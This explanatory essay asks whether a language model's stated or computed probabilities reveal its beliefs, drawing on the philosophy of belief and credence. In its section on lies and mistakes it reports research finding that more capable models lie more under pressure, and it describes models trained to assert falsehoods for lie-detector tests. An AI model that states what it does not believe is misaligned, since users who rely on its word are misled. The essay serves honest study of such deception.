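# Whether a language model's elicited probabilities determine what it believes

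## The question and the terms it uses

Language models are computer programs that generate text; ChatGPT and Claude run on them. People can get a language model to attach a probability to almost any claim, such as one about an election, a diagnosis or a mathematical conjecture, usually by asking it. Researchers can also compute a probability from the model's outputs or read one from its internal activity. In this report, an *elicited probability* is a number obtained in any of these ways. Researchers often describe such numbers as the model's beliefs. Whether the numbers determine what a model believes depends as much on what belief is as on how language models work.

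In an invented case, four contestants, A, B, C and D, compete for a prize that exactly one of them will win. A model asked for their chances gives A 40%, B 30%, C 20% and D 10%. It answers "A" when asked "Who will win?" but "No" when asked "Will A win?" Does the model believe that A will win?

Each reply looks reasonable on its own. The percentages add up to 100. A is the favourite, so anyone who has to name a winner should name A. A is also more likely to lose than to win, so "No" is the safer reply to the yes-or-no question. But "A" and "No" contradict each other if we read them as plain statements of belief, and it isn't obvious how we could use the percentages to decide which one the model believes, or whether it believes either.

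### Two steps from a number to a belief

Inferring what a model believes from an elicited probability, such as 40%, takes two steps. The first is to infer a *credence*, the model's own degree of confidence, from the elicited number. The second is to infer a *belief*, the all-or-nothing attitude of taking something to be true, from that credence. Either inference can fail even if the other is sound.

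Suppose the model wrote "40%" because a careful forecaster would have written it. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) discusses the possibility, which machine-learning researchers had already raised, that a model might produce very good probabilities by imitating a person who produces them. The model's own credence that A will win could then be 0.9, or it could have no such credence. We could not infer its credence from the number it wrote, but we may still be able to infer its belief from its credence. For instance, if a credence of 0.9 is always enough for belief, a model with that credence in A's victory believes that A will win, whatever percentage it wrote.

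Even if 0.4 is exactly the model's credence, it may still be unclear what the model believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives a version of the usual illustration, a lottery. Many people find it natural to say that a person holding one ticket in a fair lottery may be 99.99% confident of losing and yet not believe that they will lose, regarding it instead as an open question. The same person may simply believe that their son is at school, while being a good deal less confident of that. If that description is right, knowing all of this person's credences exactly would not be enough to work out their beliefs. Some philosophers reject the description. On the threshold view, to believe something is to have a credence in it above some level, and a ticket holder that confident of losing does believe that they will lose.

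Most experiments on language models concern the step from number to credence. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), for example, compares a single stated probability (one that the model writes out when asked) with a belief inferred from many of the model's responses. It reports that the stated probability recovers over 90% of the inferred belief's predictive performance for the best models, and much less for weak models. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) sets out a test of whether a model's stated probabilities could be the ones behind its choices. Both papers use "belief" to mean a probability, which is closer to what philosophers call credence. Even a perfect result on such a test would not solve the lottery problem.

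### Propositions and beliefs

A *proposition* is what a declarative sentence says. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositions* defines propositions by two roles: they are what different people can believe or doubt in common, and they are what is true or false in the first instance. A question is neither true nor false, so "Who will win?" does not express a proposition, but the answer "A" presumably does. It could be short for "A will win" or for "A is the most likely winner". A model that gives A a 40% chance and nobody else more than 30% should be nearly certain that A is the most likely winner. The puzzle about the contest concerns the proposition that A will win.

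To believe a proposition, in the philosophers' sense, is to take it to be true. This sense is less demanding than the everyday one, since it requires no conviction or reflection. Most beliefs in this sense are mundane, such as the belief that one has a head or that there is a mug on the desk. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) point out in *Belief* that speakers use "I believe that..." both to express faith-like conviction and to signal that they are unsure. It is therefore safer to identify beliefs by what they do. On an account that Mandelbaum and Ballarini describe as common, evidence tends to produce beliefs, people tend to act as though their beliefs were true, and people take them for granted when reasoning about something else.

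Failing to believe that A will win is different from believing that A will not win. Someone who suspends judgement, or who has never thought about A, does the first but not the second. So the model's "No", if sincere, expresses more than a lack of belief that A will win. It seems to express a belief that A will not win, an outcome with a probability of 60% on the model's percentages.

The question assumes that a language model can have beliefs, which is in dispute. Philosophers used to attribute beliefs to thermostats and chess computers only under theories that require little more than the right dispositions to behave. Mandelbaum and Ballarini think language models might count as believers under a wider range of theories if their internal representations are complex enough.

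### Credence as a fair price

Credences run from 0, for certainty that a proposition is false, to 1, for certainty that it is true. At 0.5 a person thinks it as likely true as false. The standard way to give the numbers in between a meaning is through betting. Imagine a ticket that pays one dollar if A wins and nothing otherwise. For someone whose credence in A's victory is 0.4, the expected value of the ticket is

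0.4 × $1 + 0.6 × $0 = $0.40.

At 35 cents, this person has an expected gain of 5 cents from buying the ticket. At 45 cents, they would do better to sell one than to buy one. At 40 cents, they have no reason to prefer buying or selling, so 40 cents is their fair price. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti defined a person's degree of belief that something will happen as their fair price for a ticket worth one unit if it happens and nothing otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* sets out this definition.

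This definition has problems. A person may refuse to bet, or may have one price for buying a bet and another for selling it. They may bet against their real opinion to mislead other bettors. Placing a bet can also change the opinion it was supposed to measure, as when a large bet on "I will sleep well tonight" keeps someone awake. A dollar means more to a pauper than to a billionaire. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain bet that the world would end, though he could hardly have used the million pounds he stood to win. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* explain that when nobody can check a claim, the price of a ticket on it may reflect the chance that the claim is true *and* that someone pays out, which can be much lower than the chance that it is true.

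We can fix some of these problems if we measure the prizes by how much the person values them instead of in dollars, or ask which price the person regards as fair, whether or not they ever bet. A deeper objection involves an imagined monk who has no preferences at all. He has no betting prices, since no outcome is worth more to him than any other, but he may still think rain is more likely than snow. Those who think such a monk is possible conclude that a fair price is good evidence of a credence but does not constitute it. Other philosophers still defend a close tie between credence and preference.

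Keeling and Street describe the same divide as between behaviourists, who treat credences as constructs derived from a pattern of choices, and mentalists, who treat them as real states that help to cause the choices. They argue that researchers who attribute credences to language models mean it in the mentalist sense. If so, a model's willingness to pay 40 cents for the ticket would be evidence of its credence, but that evidence could be misleading.

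### Coherence and calibration

A set of credences is *coherent* if it obeys the rules of probability. The model's four numbers do, because exactly one contestant will win and the numbers sum to 1. Coherence also requires 0.6 for the proposition that A will not win and 0.7 for the proposition that A or B will win.

Betting gives a reason to care about coherence. Suppose a person has credences of 0.4 in A and 0.3 in B but only 0.6 in "A or B". A bookmaker buys from them, for 60 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if A or B wins, and sells them separate dollar tickets on A and on B for 40 and 30 cents. The bookmaker is now 10 cents ahead and stays ahead whoever wins, because each side owes the other a dollar if A or B wins and neither owes anything if C or D wins. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. A person is open to one if and only if the prices they bet at are incoherent.

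Coherence is easy to achieve, however, since a forecaster who gives D 100% and everyone else 0% is coherent. A forecaster is *calibrated* if about 70% of the claims they give 70% turn out true, and likewise for other percentages. It takes a long record of forecasts, not just one contest, to tell whether the model is calibrated. Even a forecaster who knows nothing about the contestants can be both coherent and exactly calibrated by giving each of them 25% in every four-way contest, because one claim in four comes true. A good imitator of a calibrated forecaster is also calibrated, so neither property shows that the numbers are anyone's credences.

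### Next words and true claims

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Given some text, it turns each token into a list of numbers, passes the lists through many layers of computation that combine information from different parts of the text, and then estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) gives the example "Mike Trout plays for the", after which a model might predict "Angels", the name of a baseball team. To produce text, the software picks a token at random, weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again. After "Who directed Fight Club?" it may pick "David" and then "Fincher". The same process produced the reply "40%" in the contest, and might have produced "45%" on another run.

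The probability that a word comes next is therefore a probability about text. After "The Moon is made of green", the word "cheese" is very likely, and this has nothing to do with what the Moon is made of. The gap is narrower when the text is a direct question, but it does not close. Say that after "Will A win?" the model gives the token "Yes" a probability of 0.3. Keeling and Street list several reasons not to read that as a credence of 0.3 that A will win:

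- "yes", "sure" and "absolutely" would also affirm the proposition, and each has a probability of its own.
- Some probability goes to tokens that are no answer at all, such as "triangle".
- Some goes to "probably" or "unsure", which express an opinion that is neither a yes nor a no, and there is no obvious rule for adding a 12% chance of writing "probably" to a 30% chance of writing "Yes".
- Rewording the question as "Is it true that A will win?" can change all of these numbers, although the proposition is the same.

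A stated probability can cause a different confusion, between the number the model writes and its chance of writing that number. A model that replies "40%" when asked how likely A is may have had a one-in-five chance of writing "40%", but that chance is not part of its stated estimate for A.

Asking the model outright what it believes doesn't help much either. Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that a model would answer by consulting an internal record of its opinions, since it only has to produce a reasonable answer of the kind its training favours. With people, we can also watch what they do. Someone who keeps buying shares, for example, presumably expects them to rise. Levinstein and Herrmann thought in 2023 that models offered little behaviour of this kind because all they did was emit tokens. That has become less true as developers have used models as agents that make choices.

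### Lies and mistakes

To tell a model's lies from its mistakes, we need to know what it believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that departs from what the model believes and is intended to make someone accept it as true. A model that sincerely passes on a false belief is therefore inaccurate but not lying. Across the 27 models tested, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). A test that treated every error as a lie would have wrongly shown honesty increasing with computing power.

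To find out what a model believes, Ren and colleagues ask it about the proposition three times without any pressure to deceive. For yes-or-no propositions, they also ask two indirect questions. If the answers conflict, they record "no belief" and don't count anything the model then says about the proposition as a lie.

Training can also make it unclear what a model believes. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, consider a model that developers have trained to claim that the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still believes otherwise, but it might have come to believe the claim, or it might produce the words as a reflex, with no belief either way. The three researchers surveyed seven families of models built to test lie detectors and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. They also concluded that current detectors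 cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

Suppose the model in the contest example works for a bookmaker and tells a customer, who relies on it, that A will win, but B wins. The model was wrong, but whether it lied depends on what counts as belief, even if its percentages stay the same. If believing something takes a credence above one half, and the model's credence that A will win really is 0.4, then it believed that A would not win, and it lied. If settling on A as the best answer to "Who will win?" is enough for belief, it was sincere but mistaken. Under the rule that Ren and colleagues use, its conflicting answers would probably count as no belief, so it would not have lied.

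## How philosophers distinguish belief from credence

Whether the bookmaker's model lied depended on what a belief is, so it helps to ask what beliefs do that credences don't. Decisions are a good place to look. Ross and Schroeder (2011), in *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment*, describe a man called Renzo who has twenty minutes to return a rented DVD. The express train costs $3 and will get him to the shop in time. The Broadway train costs $2, but it is as likely as not to skip his stop, in which case he will also owe a $5 fine. His expected cost on the Broadway train is

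0.5 × $2 + 0.5 × $7 = $4.50,

so he takes the express.

Renzo uses his credence of 0.5 to weigh a risk. The dollar figures depend on things he takes for granted, such as that the fares haven't changed and that nobody will mug him on the way. He isn't certain of these things, but if he gave every such possibility its own probability, he wouldn't have time to choose a train before the shop closed. Ross and Schroeder conclude that people, having limited minds, need automatic dispositions to treat some uncertain propositions as true in their reasoning. They argue that having a belief consists at least partly in having such a disposition.

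People have to override this disposition when a mistake could do serious harm. In another of their examples, Sarah has heard from Hannah that the sandwich on the right of the fridge is almond butter. When a friend with no allergies asks for almond butter, Sarah says "The sandwich on the right is an almond butter sandwich" and offers it. When her nephew visits, who could die from eating peanut butter, she gives him tuna, because she can't tell almond butter from peanut butter by looking. She has the same evidence both times. On this account, she can keep her belief about the sandwich without relying on it when her nephew's life is at stake.

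Beliefs also underlie assertions, as Sarah's remark to her friend illustrates. To commit herself to less, she could have said "probably". Williamson (2020) notes in *Knowledge, Credence, and the Strength of Belief* that "Probably she is in Spain" can be a more tentative way of saying that she is in Spain, whereas "It is probable that she is in Spain" is a firm statement about a probability.

In *Inquiry and Belief*, Friedman (2019) argues that belief also settles questions in a way that a degree of belief can't. In one example, the fictional detective Inspector Morse is investigating the murder of a doctor, but an old enemy has planted false memories that convince him he killed her himself. He still interviews witnesses and takes notes to avoid suspicion, but he is only pretending to inquire, since he thinks he has the answer. A detective who is 95% sure of the culprit, however, may well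 go on looking. Some philosophers reply that a detective can also *believe* that the butler did it and go on looking, so belief doesn't always settle questions either.

Philosophers also dispute the role of belief in reasoning. Wimmer (2021) holds that a person can believe something without being disposed to reason from it. In *Reasoning simplifying attitudes*, Alexander Dinges accepts that beliefs simplify reasoning but argues that high credences do so just as well. He claims that a person with a high credence in a proposition is also disposed to treat it as true. If Dinges is right, Renzo might need only credences, some of which he rounds up to certainty for the length of a train journey.

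### Which attitude is basic

On the *credence-first* view, which usually takes the form of the threshold view, a belief is nothing more than a credence. In *Credence*, Moon and Jackson compare this to being a millionaire, which is nothing more than having enough money, a comparison they take from the philosopher Mark Kaplan. Isaac Levi, Ralph Wedgwood, Roger Clarke and Daniel Greco have defended versions in which belief requires a credence of 1. Others set the threshold lower, or let it rise with the stakes, as Dorit Ganson does and Brian Weatherson did in 2005.

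Kaplan also posed the best-known challenge to the view that people have beliefs in addition to credences. If acting on beliefs would lead to the same choices as acting on credences, beliefs are superfluous. If the choices would differ, we should act on the credences, which reflect differences in probability that beliefs do not. Some philosophers, such as Richard Jeffrey, have gone further and doubted that people have beliefs at all.

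Equating belief with a credence of 1 is simple, but it has problems, which Jackson describes in *The relationship between belief and credence*. Under standard decision theory, a person with credence 1 in sunshine tomorrow should bet on it at any odds, but hardly anyone who believes it will be sunny would do that. People are also more confident of some of their beliefs than of others. Defenders reply that credence 1 is not certainty, and they loosen the connection between credence and betting.

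On the *belief-first* view, a credence is a kind of belief. To have a credence of 0.9 that it will rain is to believe that rain is 90% likely. Gilbert Harman and Richard Holton are sympathetic to giving belief priority, and Moon and Jackson defend this version at length, although only Moon holds it. "Likely" here refers to what philosophers call *evidential* or *epistemic* probability, which is how well a person's evidence supports a claim. It can't mean a frequency or a physical chance. Before working out 567 × 123, someone might say that the answer is very unlikely to be 69,741, and afterwards that it is very likely, because their evidence has changed even though the arithmetic hasn't.

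The main argument for treating credences as beliefs about probability is that such beliefs seem able to do whatever credences do. Someone who believes that a horse has a 70% chance of winning will bet accordingly, and decision theory can take that belief as its input. The view also explains why it sounds contradictory to say that Fred is confident it will rain but doesn't believe that rain is likely. Lennertz (2025), in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability*, adds that some thoughts about likelihood are too complicated to be a degree of confidence. Amy might think it 50% likely that her package came if the postman is at least twice as likely to be back from holiday as the post office is to have lost it. This is much easier to understand as a thought about a complicated proposition than as a single number attached to a simple one.

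Keith Frankish objects that small children and animals can be more or less confident without having any concept of probability. Moon and Jackson answer that the concept may be simpler than it looks, since it seems natural to say that a dog thinks one person is more likely to feed it than another. They suggest that when bees check the better of two nectar sources first, a mechanism inside the bee produces the behaviour, and the bee itself has no degree of confidence. The same distinction would apply to a computer, so showing that it contains machinery that handles probabilities would not be enough to show that it has credences.

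*Dualists* hold that people have both attitudes and that neither is a form of the other. Elizabeth Jackson, Lara Buchak, Jonathan Weisberg, and Ross and Schroeder have all argued for this position or for claims that support it. They answer Kaplan's challenge by pointing to roles that credences can't fill, such as simplifying Renzo's decision. Buchak adds that we blame people because we believe they did something, and a statistic that makes their guilt very probable doesn't seem to be enough. However, dualism makes the mind more complicated, since it has to contain beliefs, credences and beliefs about probabilities, and the dualist has to explain why we need all of them.

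### Belief without confidence, confidence without belief

If belief and credence are separate, it should be possible to have one without the other. In *Epistemic Akrasia and Belief-Credence Dualism*, Jackson and Tan describe Taylor, who believes that her close friends and family think ill of her. Her only apparent evidence is that they have been speaking less lately, but she has just moved to a new country for a demanding job, which easily explains it. She therefore has a low credence that they think ill of her, yet she still believes it even though she knows she shouldn't.

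On the credence-first view, Taylor's credence is too low for her to have this belief. The view also has trouble explaining what is irrational about her, since her remaining attitude, a low credence that fits her evidence, looks reasonable. A defender could lower the threshold for belief until Taylor's credence meets it. Jackson and Tan reply that Taylor treats her low credence as a reason to give up the belief, so if the belief were the credence, it would be a reason against itself.

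Jackson and Tan also use the case against the belief-first view. On that view, Taylor believes two different propositions: that her family think ill of her, and that this is unlikely. Jackson and Tan find it more natural to say that she has two attitudes to the same proposition, but they admit that this won't persuade a committed opponent. This is the weaker half of their argument, because two conflicting beliefs seem a fair description of Taylor's trouble.

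The stronger half depends on Taylor really believing what she thinks is unlikely. One could say instead that she *fears* it, or that her confidence changes with her mood. Jackson and Tan answer that such cases are familiar, and they give another example, a jealous man who can't shake the belief that his partner is cheating even though he isn't at all confident of it. They add that the belief and the low credence need not both be in mind at once. That makes the case more realistic but also easier to explain away, since the person's credence may just have changed from one time to the other. If Jackson and Tan are right, however, Taylor could sincerely give a low probability when asked, and anyone who inferred her belief from it would be wrong.

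Williamson gives an example of high probability without outright belief. A juror hears strong evidence against the accused and raises the probability she assigns to his guilt. But she holds off believing that he is guilty, because she doesn't want to make up her mind before both sides have finished presenting their case. For Williamson, believing something outright means being disposed to rely on it as a premise when deciding what to do. The juror relies on the premise that the accused is very probably guilty. Unlike the premise that he is guilty, this doesn't imply that looking at further evidence would be a waste of time.

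Weatherson (2024), in *Rationality*, describes a scientist, Marie, who knows that an event has a 99.9% chance of happening and whose credence matches. Asked whether it will happen, she says that it probably will but that there is a one in a thousand chance it won't. It doesn't happen. Weatherson says that Marie made no mistake, but that someone who believed it would happen did make one, even if it was excusable. If so, her credence of 0.999 was not a belief that the event would happen. A credence-first philosopher can reply that Marie did have a false belief, and that we don't notice the error because she had such good reasons for the belief.

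### Credence 1 without belief

Weatherson gives two arguments that even a credence of 1 is not enough for belief. On this view, Marie and the juror might still lack belief even if their credences rose to 1.

Williamson devised the coin argument on which Weatherson draws. In a simplified version, someone will toss a fair coin infinitely many times. Compare two propositions:

- *Any heads*: at least one toss lands heads.
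- *Later heads*: at least one toss after the first lands heads.

"Any heads" is false only if "later heads" is false and the first toss also lands tails. So if *x* is the probability that "later heads" is false, the probability that "any heads" is false is *x*/2. But each proposition is false only if every toss in an infinite run of fair tosses lands tails, so the two probabilities should be equal. Then *x* = *x*/2, so *x* is 0 and both propositions have a probability of 1.

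A bet on "any heads" is still slightly better than the same bet on "later heads", because it also wins if the first toss lands heads and all the others land tails. A person who prefers it for that reason leaves open the possibility that "later heads" is false. They give "later heads" a credence of 1 but don't take it for granted, so on Weatherson's account they don't believe it. Williamson argues that a person can give a possibility zero credence without ruling it out. He says a cautious person can match their credences to the known chances and still keep an open mind about the coin, and that nothing about this seems psychologically impossible.

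Weatherson also gives an example that doesn't involve infinity. Two players each play a card, up or down. Both get a dollar if at least one plays up, and nothing otherwise. Each knows that the other is rational and cares only about the money. Suppose there is exactly one rational credence, *x*, that a given player will play up. Playing up earns a dollar for certain, and playing down earns an average of *x* dollars. If *x* were less than 1, every rational player would play up, which would make *x* equal to 1. So *x* must be 1. But then both cards have an expected value of one dollar, and a rational player has no reason to prefer up. Weatherson argues that nobody can therefore *know* that a player will play up, even though the rational credence is 1, and that people who can see that they couldn't know something shouldn't fully believe it.

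The obvious objection is that up is safer, since it can't lose even if the other player blunders. Weatherson replies that the description of the payoffs might also be mistaken, in which case up could lose too, and that the players have no reason to take either remote possibility more seriously than the other. The game argument needs more assumptions than the coin argument, and Weatherson acknowledges that both are controversial. If either argument works, a probability of 100% would not establish that a model believes a claim, even if it were exactly the model's credence.

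### A problem for beliefs about probability

The belief-first view faces its own difficulty, the *inscrutable evidence argument*. In Jason Konek's version, which Lennertz discusses, Amy knows that her package came if and only if the prime number 2^82,589,933 − 1 ends in 1 or 3. She also knows that a prime that large must end in 1, 3, 7 or 9. She hasn't worked out which digit this one ends in, so her credence that the package came is 0.5.

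But Amy can multiply and subtract, so her evidence entails the answer. She knows that the evidential probability of delivery is either 0 or 1, and therefore not 0.5. So she has a credence of 0.5 without believing that the evidential probability is 0.5, the belief supposed to constitute that credence.

Moon and Jackson had replied to a similar case by counting the person's uncertainty about the evidence as part of the evidence. On that view, Amy's total evidence would be evenly balanced, and she could believe that the probability is 50% after all. Lennertz prefers to distinguish belief from *acceptance*, which means relying on a proposition for some purpose without being committed to its truth. People accept Newton's laws to work out where a water balloon will land, even if they think the laws are strictly false. Similarly, Zelda keeps calculating a restaurant tip and getting either $45 or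 $55. She is short of time, so she accepts that it is $50 and asks each of the five diners for $10, even though she knows $50 is wrong. Amy can likewise accept that delivery is 50% likely, which would explain why she takes an even bet on it or asks a neighbour to look for the package.

Lennertz leaves open whether Amy's acceptance is itself a credence. If it is, credences are still thoughts about probability, but they aren't always beliefs. If it isn't, Amy only behaves as though she had a credence of 0.5. Lennertz leans towards the second view, because credences ought to obey the rules of probability and it is less clear that acceptances must. For example, Amy might do no harm by accepting both 45% and 55% if either figure would lead her to call the neighbour. On this view, Amy's bets don't reliably show her credence, because a number that guides all of someone's choices might be only a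 working assumption.

### What makes any state a belief

The dispute about belief and credence does not settle what a person, an animal or a machine needs in order to have beliefs at all. Three kinds of answer are common, and each requires different evidence.

*Representationalists*, such as Jerry Fodor, hold that a belief is a representation stored in the mind that responds to evidence and guides action. To show that a system believes Paris is in France, one would look inside it for a state that carries this information, then check that the system uses it: changing the state should change what the system infers and does. Finding the information would not be enough, because people can also store sentences that they are only imagining or think are false. Representationalists also have to account for obvious propositions that nobody has considered, such as that Napoleon never owned a mobile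 phone. They can say that we believe these only in the sense that we could easily derive them from what we have stored.

On a *dispositional* account, which Gilbert Ryle and Eric Schwitzgebel have defended in different forms, believing something is like being extraverted: it is a matter of how someone tends to act and react in many situations, rather than of having a single inner item. Evidence of belief would then be a broad and stable pattern. For example, a system might say that Paris is in France when asked in different ways, plan journeys accordingly and show something like surprise at a map that puts it elsewhere. One correct answer would be very little evidence. Where the pattern is mixed, as it may be with Taylor, there might be no plain yes-or-no answer to whether someone believes something.

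*Interpretationists*, among them Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, hold that a system has the beliefs attributed to it by the best overall interpretation of its behaviour, the one that predicts what it does and makes sense of it as rational. For example, someone playing against a chess computer can often predict its moves by assuming that it wants to win and believes its queen is in danger. For Dennett, having beliefs just is being reliably predictable in this way. Davidson thought that only creatures with language could have beliefs. The relevant evidence is whether attributing beliefs to a system predicts its behaviour better than simpler explanations do. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* infers a probability from many of a model's responses and uses it to predict others. This fits the interpretationist approach well, though an interpretationist would want to see a wide range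 of behaviour.

These accounts can disagree about the same system. A machine that looked up every answer in a gigantic table could have the right dispositions without the internal states that representationalists require. If a probe found a representation of a proposition inside a language model, a representationalist would be interested even if the model behaved erratically, but an interpretationist would want to know whether the finding helped to predict anything.

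### If every credence were known

Suppose a system does have credences and we know all of them exactly. Those credences determine its beliefs if two systems can't differ in their beliefs without also differing in their credences, even if beliefs and credences are different things. Philosophers call this relation *supervenience*, and Jackson lists it as one of the things people may mean when they say that belief "reduces" to credence.

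On a credence-first view with a fixed threshold, credences determine beliefs, and we could infer the beliefs from the credences once we knew the threshold. If the threshold depends on the stakes, we also need to know the situation. Sarah's credence about the sandwich could be the same at both lunches, but it might amount to belief only at the lunch with her friend.

On the belief-first view, if we know a system's credences, we know what it believes about probabilities, but not necessarily whether it believes the propositions themselves. For example, we can know that someone believes rain is 95% likely without knowing whether they believe it will rain, unless the first belief always brings the second. Moon and Jackson note that a belief-first philosopher could add a rule that it does.

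Dualists, who hold that belief and credence are distinct attitudes, can disagree about whether a person's credences reveal their beliefs. Jackson's *On the Independence of Belief and Credence* notes that distinct attitudes might still always occur together, as hearts and kidneys do in mammals. If belief always accompanied a credence above some level, credences would be a perfect guide to beliefs. Jackson thinks the two are much less closely connected than that, and cites Friedman's argument that a person with no evidence for or against an ordinary proposition may suspend judgement about it whatever their credence. Two jurors could then both have a credence of 0.95 that the accused is guilty, while only one believes it. Finding out whether each juror was still open to the defence's arguments would be more useful for telling which one believes it than asking for a more precise probability.

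## Believing as having a high enough credence

If the threshold view is right and one fixed threshold applies to everybody, two jurors with the same credence in a man's guilt must either both believe that he is guilty or both not believe it. The philosopher Richard Foley developed the view in the early 1990s and called it the Lockean thesis, after some remarks by John Locke. It has two forms, which Weatherson separates:

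- *Descriptive*: to believe a proposition is to have a credence in it at or above some threshold.
- *Normative*: a person can rationally believe a proposition exactly when they can rationally have a credence in it that reaches some threshold.

People who accept the descriptive form usually accept the normative form as well. A dualist could accept only the normative form, but it is less useful for finding out what someone believes. We could use it to work out what a person ought to believe from their rational credences, but people don't always believe what they ought to.

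### Where to put the threshold

Suppose a credence of 0.4 were enough for belief. A model whose credences matched its percentages in the four-way contest would have a credence of 0.4 in "A will win" and 0.6 in "A will not win", so it would believe both. A threshold of 0.5 has the same problem whenever someone thinks a proposition is as likely to be true as false.

Coherent credences in a proposition and its negation add up to 1, so both can reach the threshold for belief only if it is one half or less. Flaminio, Godo and colleagues (2025), in *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change*, therefore assume a threshold above one half, as most work on the subject does. Philosophers who allow belief at lower credences have to give up the single fixed threshold.

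The threshold could still be any number from just over 0.5 up to 1, and it is hard to see why it would be one rather than another. If the threshold were 0.98755, a person with a credence of 0.9876 would have a belief that a person with a credence of 0.9875 lacked. Weatherson, who takes this objection from Robert Stalnaker, thinks it may be the deepest problem for the view.

The usual reply is that "believes" is vague in the same way as "hot". Weatherson answers that the scientific laws about hot days are laws about temperature, whereas everyday psychology contains laws about belief itself. For example, people will generally take an easy, harmless action if they believe it is the only way to get something they want. On the threshold view, this generalisation has many exceptions, and credences rather than beliefs explain what people do. Weatherson admits that the argument begs the question,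 since a defender of the threshold view can accept that result.

### The lottery and the preface

With any threshold below 1, beliefs that each meet the threshold can be inconsistent with one another. Suppose the threshold is 0.95, and a fair lottery has 100 tickets, exactly one of which will win. Each ticket has a 99% chance of losing. Someone who knows this therefore believes that ticket 1 will lose, that ticket 2 will lose, and so on up to ticket 100. They also believe that one of the tickets will win. These 101 beliefs can't all be true. This is the *lottery paradox*, which Henry Kyburg published in 1961.

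The credence that the first *k* tickets will all lose is 1 − *k*/100. For the first five tickets it is 0.95, just enough for belief. For the first six it is 0.94, which is too low, and for all hundred it is 0.

David Makinson's *preface paradox*, from 1965, involves an author who has carefully checked every claim in a book but admits in the preface that it probably contains mistakes. Say the book makes 100 claims and the author has a credence of 0.99 in each. Say also that the claims are independent, so that finding out whether one is true would not affect the author's credence in any other. The author's credence that they are all true is then

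0.99^100 ≈ 0.37.

At a threshold of 0.95, the author believes every claim in the book but thinks it probably contains an error. If the book made 300 such claims, the author's credence that at least one was false would be about 0.951, so the author would also believe that they weren't all true.

Many people find the author in the preface paradox reasonable, and some philosophers have used the preface and lottery paradoxes to develop the threshold view instead of rejecting it. Hawthorne and Bovens (1999) follow Foley in this in *The preface, the lottery, and the logic of belief*, using different versions of the two paradoxes to work out how belief should relate to degrees of confidence.

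The lottery paradox starts from the thought that someone can rationally believe their ticket will lose, and philosophers disagree about whether that thought is intuitive. Nagel (2018), in *The Psychological Dimension of the Lottery Paradox*, quotes Julia Staffel, who finds it intuitive that nobody can rationally believe this, since they would then have no reason to buy the ticket. John Hawthorne, Daniel Rothschild and Levi Spectre find it intuitive that people can. Kyburg thought that refusing to believe something because of a small chance of error would be unreasonably sceptical, and would also rule out believing that the sun will rise tomorrow.

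In a survey by John Turri and Ori Friedman, about 80% of participants said a person thinking of buying a lottery ticket was justified in believing it would lose, while 90% said the person didn't know this. Nagel warns that some participants may have been judging whether the belief was useful to the person instead of whether the evidence supported it.

Ordinary speech is also an unreliable guide. Kevin Dorst defends the threshold view partly by pointing out that "I think her ticket will lose" sounds rational. Nagel replies that "I think" often works as a hedge, much like "probably". Stressing the "I", as in "*I* think this ticket will lose", makes the sentence more clearly about the speaker's state of mind, and it then sounds odd unless the speaker knows something others don't.

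### Why the beliefs don't combine

Both paradoxes rely on *closure*, the principle that one may believe whatever follows from what one may believe. A proposition that follows from a single belief is at least as probable as that belief, so it is also above the threshold. Flaminio and colleagues note that closure can therefore fail only when someone combines several beliefs.

In a four-way contest, a model gives A a 40% chance of winning, B 30%, C 20% and D 10%. Suppose these probabilities are its credences and the threshold for belief is 75%. The model then believes that C will lose (80%) and that D will lose (90%), but it doesn't believe that both will lose (70%).

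| Proposition | Credence | Does the model believe it? |
|---|---|---|
| C will not win | 0.8 | Yes |
| D will not win | 0.9 | Yes |
| Neither C nor D will win | 0.7 | No |

The model believes that C will lose and that D will lose, but not that both will lose. Since one of the four must win, it also doesn't believe that A or B will win. If each of the four contestants had a 25% chance of winning, the model would believe that each one would lose, and the contest would be a lottery paradox with four tickets.

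On the threshold view, a person can, without making any mistake, accept the premises of an argument, agree that the conclusion follows from them and still object to the conclusion. Stalnaker thought that nobody could intelligibly do this.

One response is to give up closure, as Kyburg and Foley did. This is a smaller loss than it may seem, because short arguments from confident premises remain fairly safe. If someone has a credence of 0.99 in each of two propositions, their credence in both together can't be lower than 0.98. The risk builds up over many premises, and in the preface case it seems right that it should. David Christensen argues from such cases that a rational person can believe two propositions without believing their conjunction. Weatherson doubts this. He adds that even if Christensen is right, the threshold view implies that failures of closure are common, and an unusual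 case about the preface of a book doesn't show that they are.

Another response is to raise the threshold to 1. If two propositions both have a credence of 1, so does their conjunction, and closure holds. With any lower threshold, someone can believe that an event will happen while also believing that it might not, as Weatherson's scientist Marie would with her credence of 0.999. A threshold of 1 rules this out. However, the model in the contest would then believe very little. It could believe that one of the four will win, but not that D will lose. A threshold of 1 would also bring back the problems of betting at any odds and of credence 1 without belief.

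### Thresholds that move

The threshold could instead depend on the situation, as it might for Sarah, who relies on her belief about the sandwich with her friend but not with her allergic nephew. Weatherson's own theory isn't a threshold view, but it illustrates how the required credence might change. On this theory, someone believes a proposition only if assuming it's true wouldn't change their answers to the questions they're interested in. They must also be prepared to take the proposition for granted in at least one possible decision.

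For example, someone has read in a reliable book that the Battle of Agincourt took place in 1415. They can take a bet that pays $1 if the date is right and costs them $10 if it is wrong. If they assume the date is right, they should obviously take the bet. If they don't assume it, and their credence is *c*, they should take the bet when

*c* × $1 > (1 − *c*) × $10,

which means when *c* is more than 10/11, or about 0.91. If the possible loss is a billion dollars instead of ten, *c* has to be more than 0.999999999. So someone whose credence is 0.999 can believe the date when they face the small bet, but not when they face the large one.

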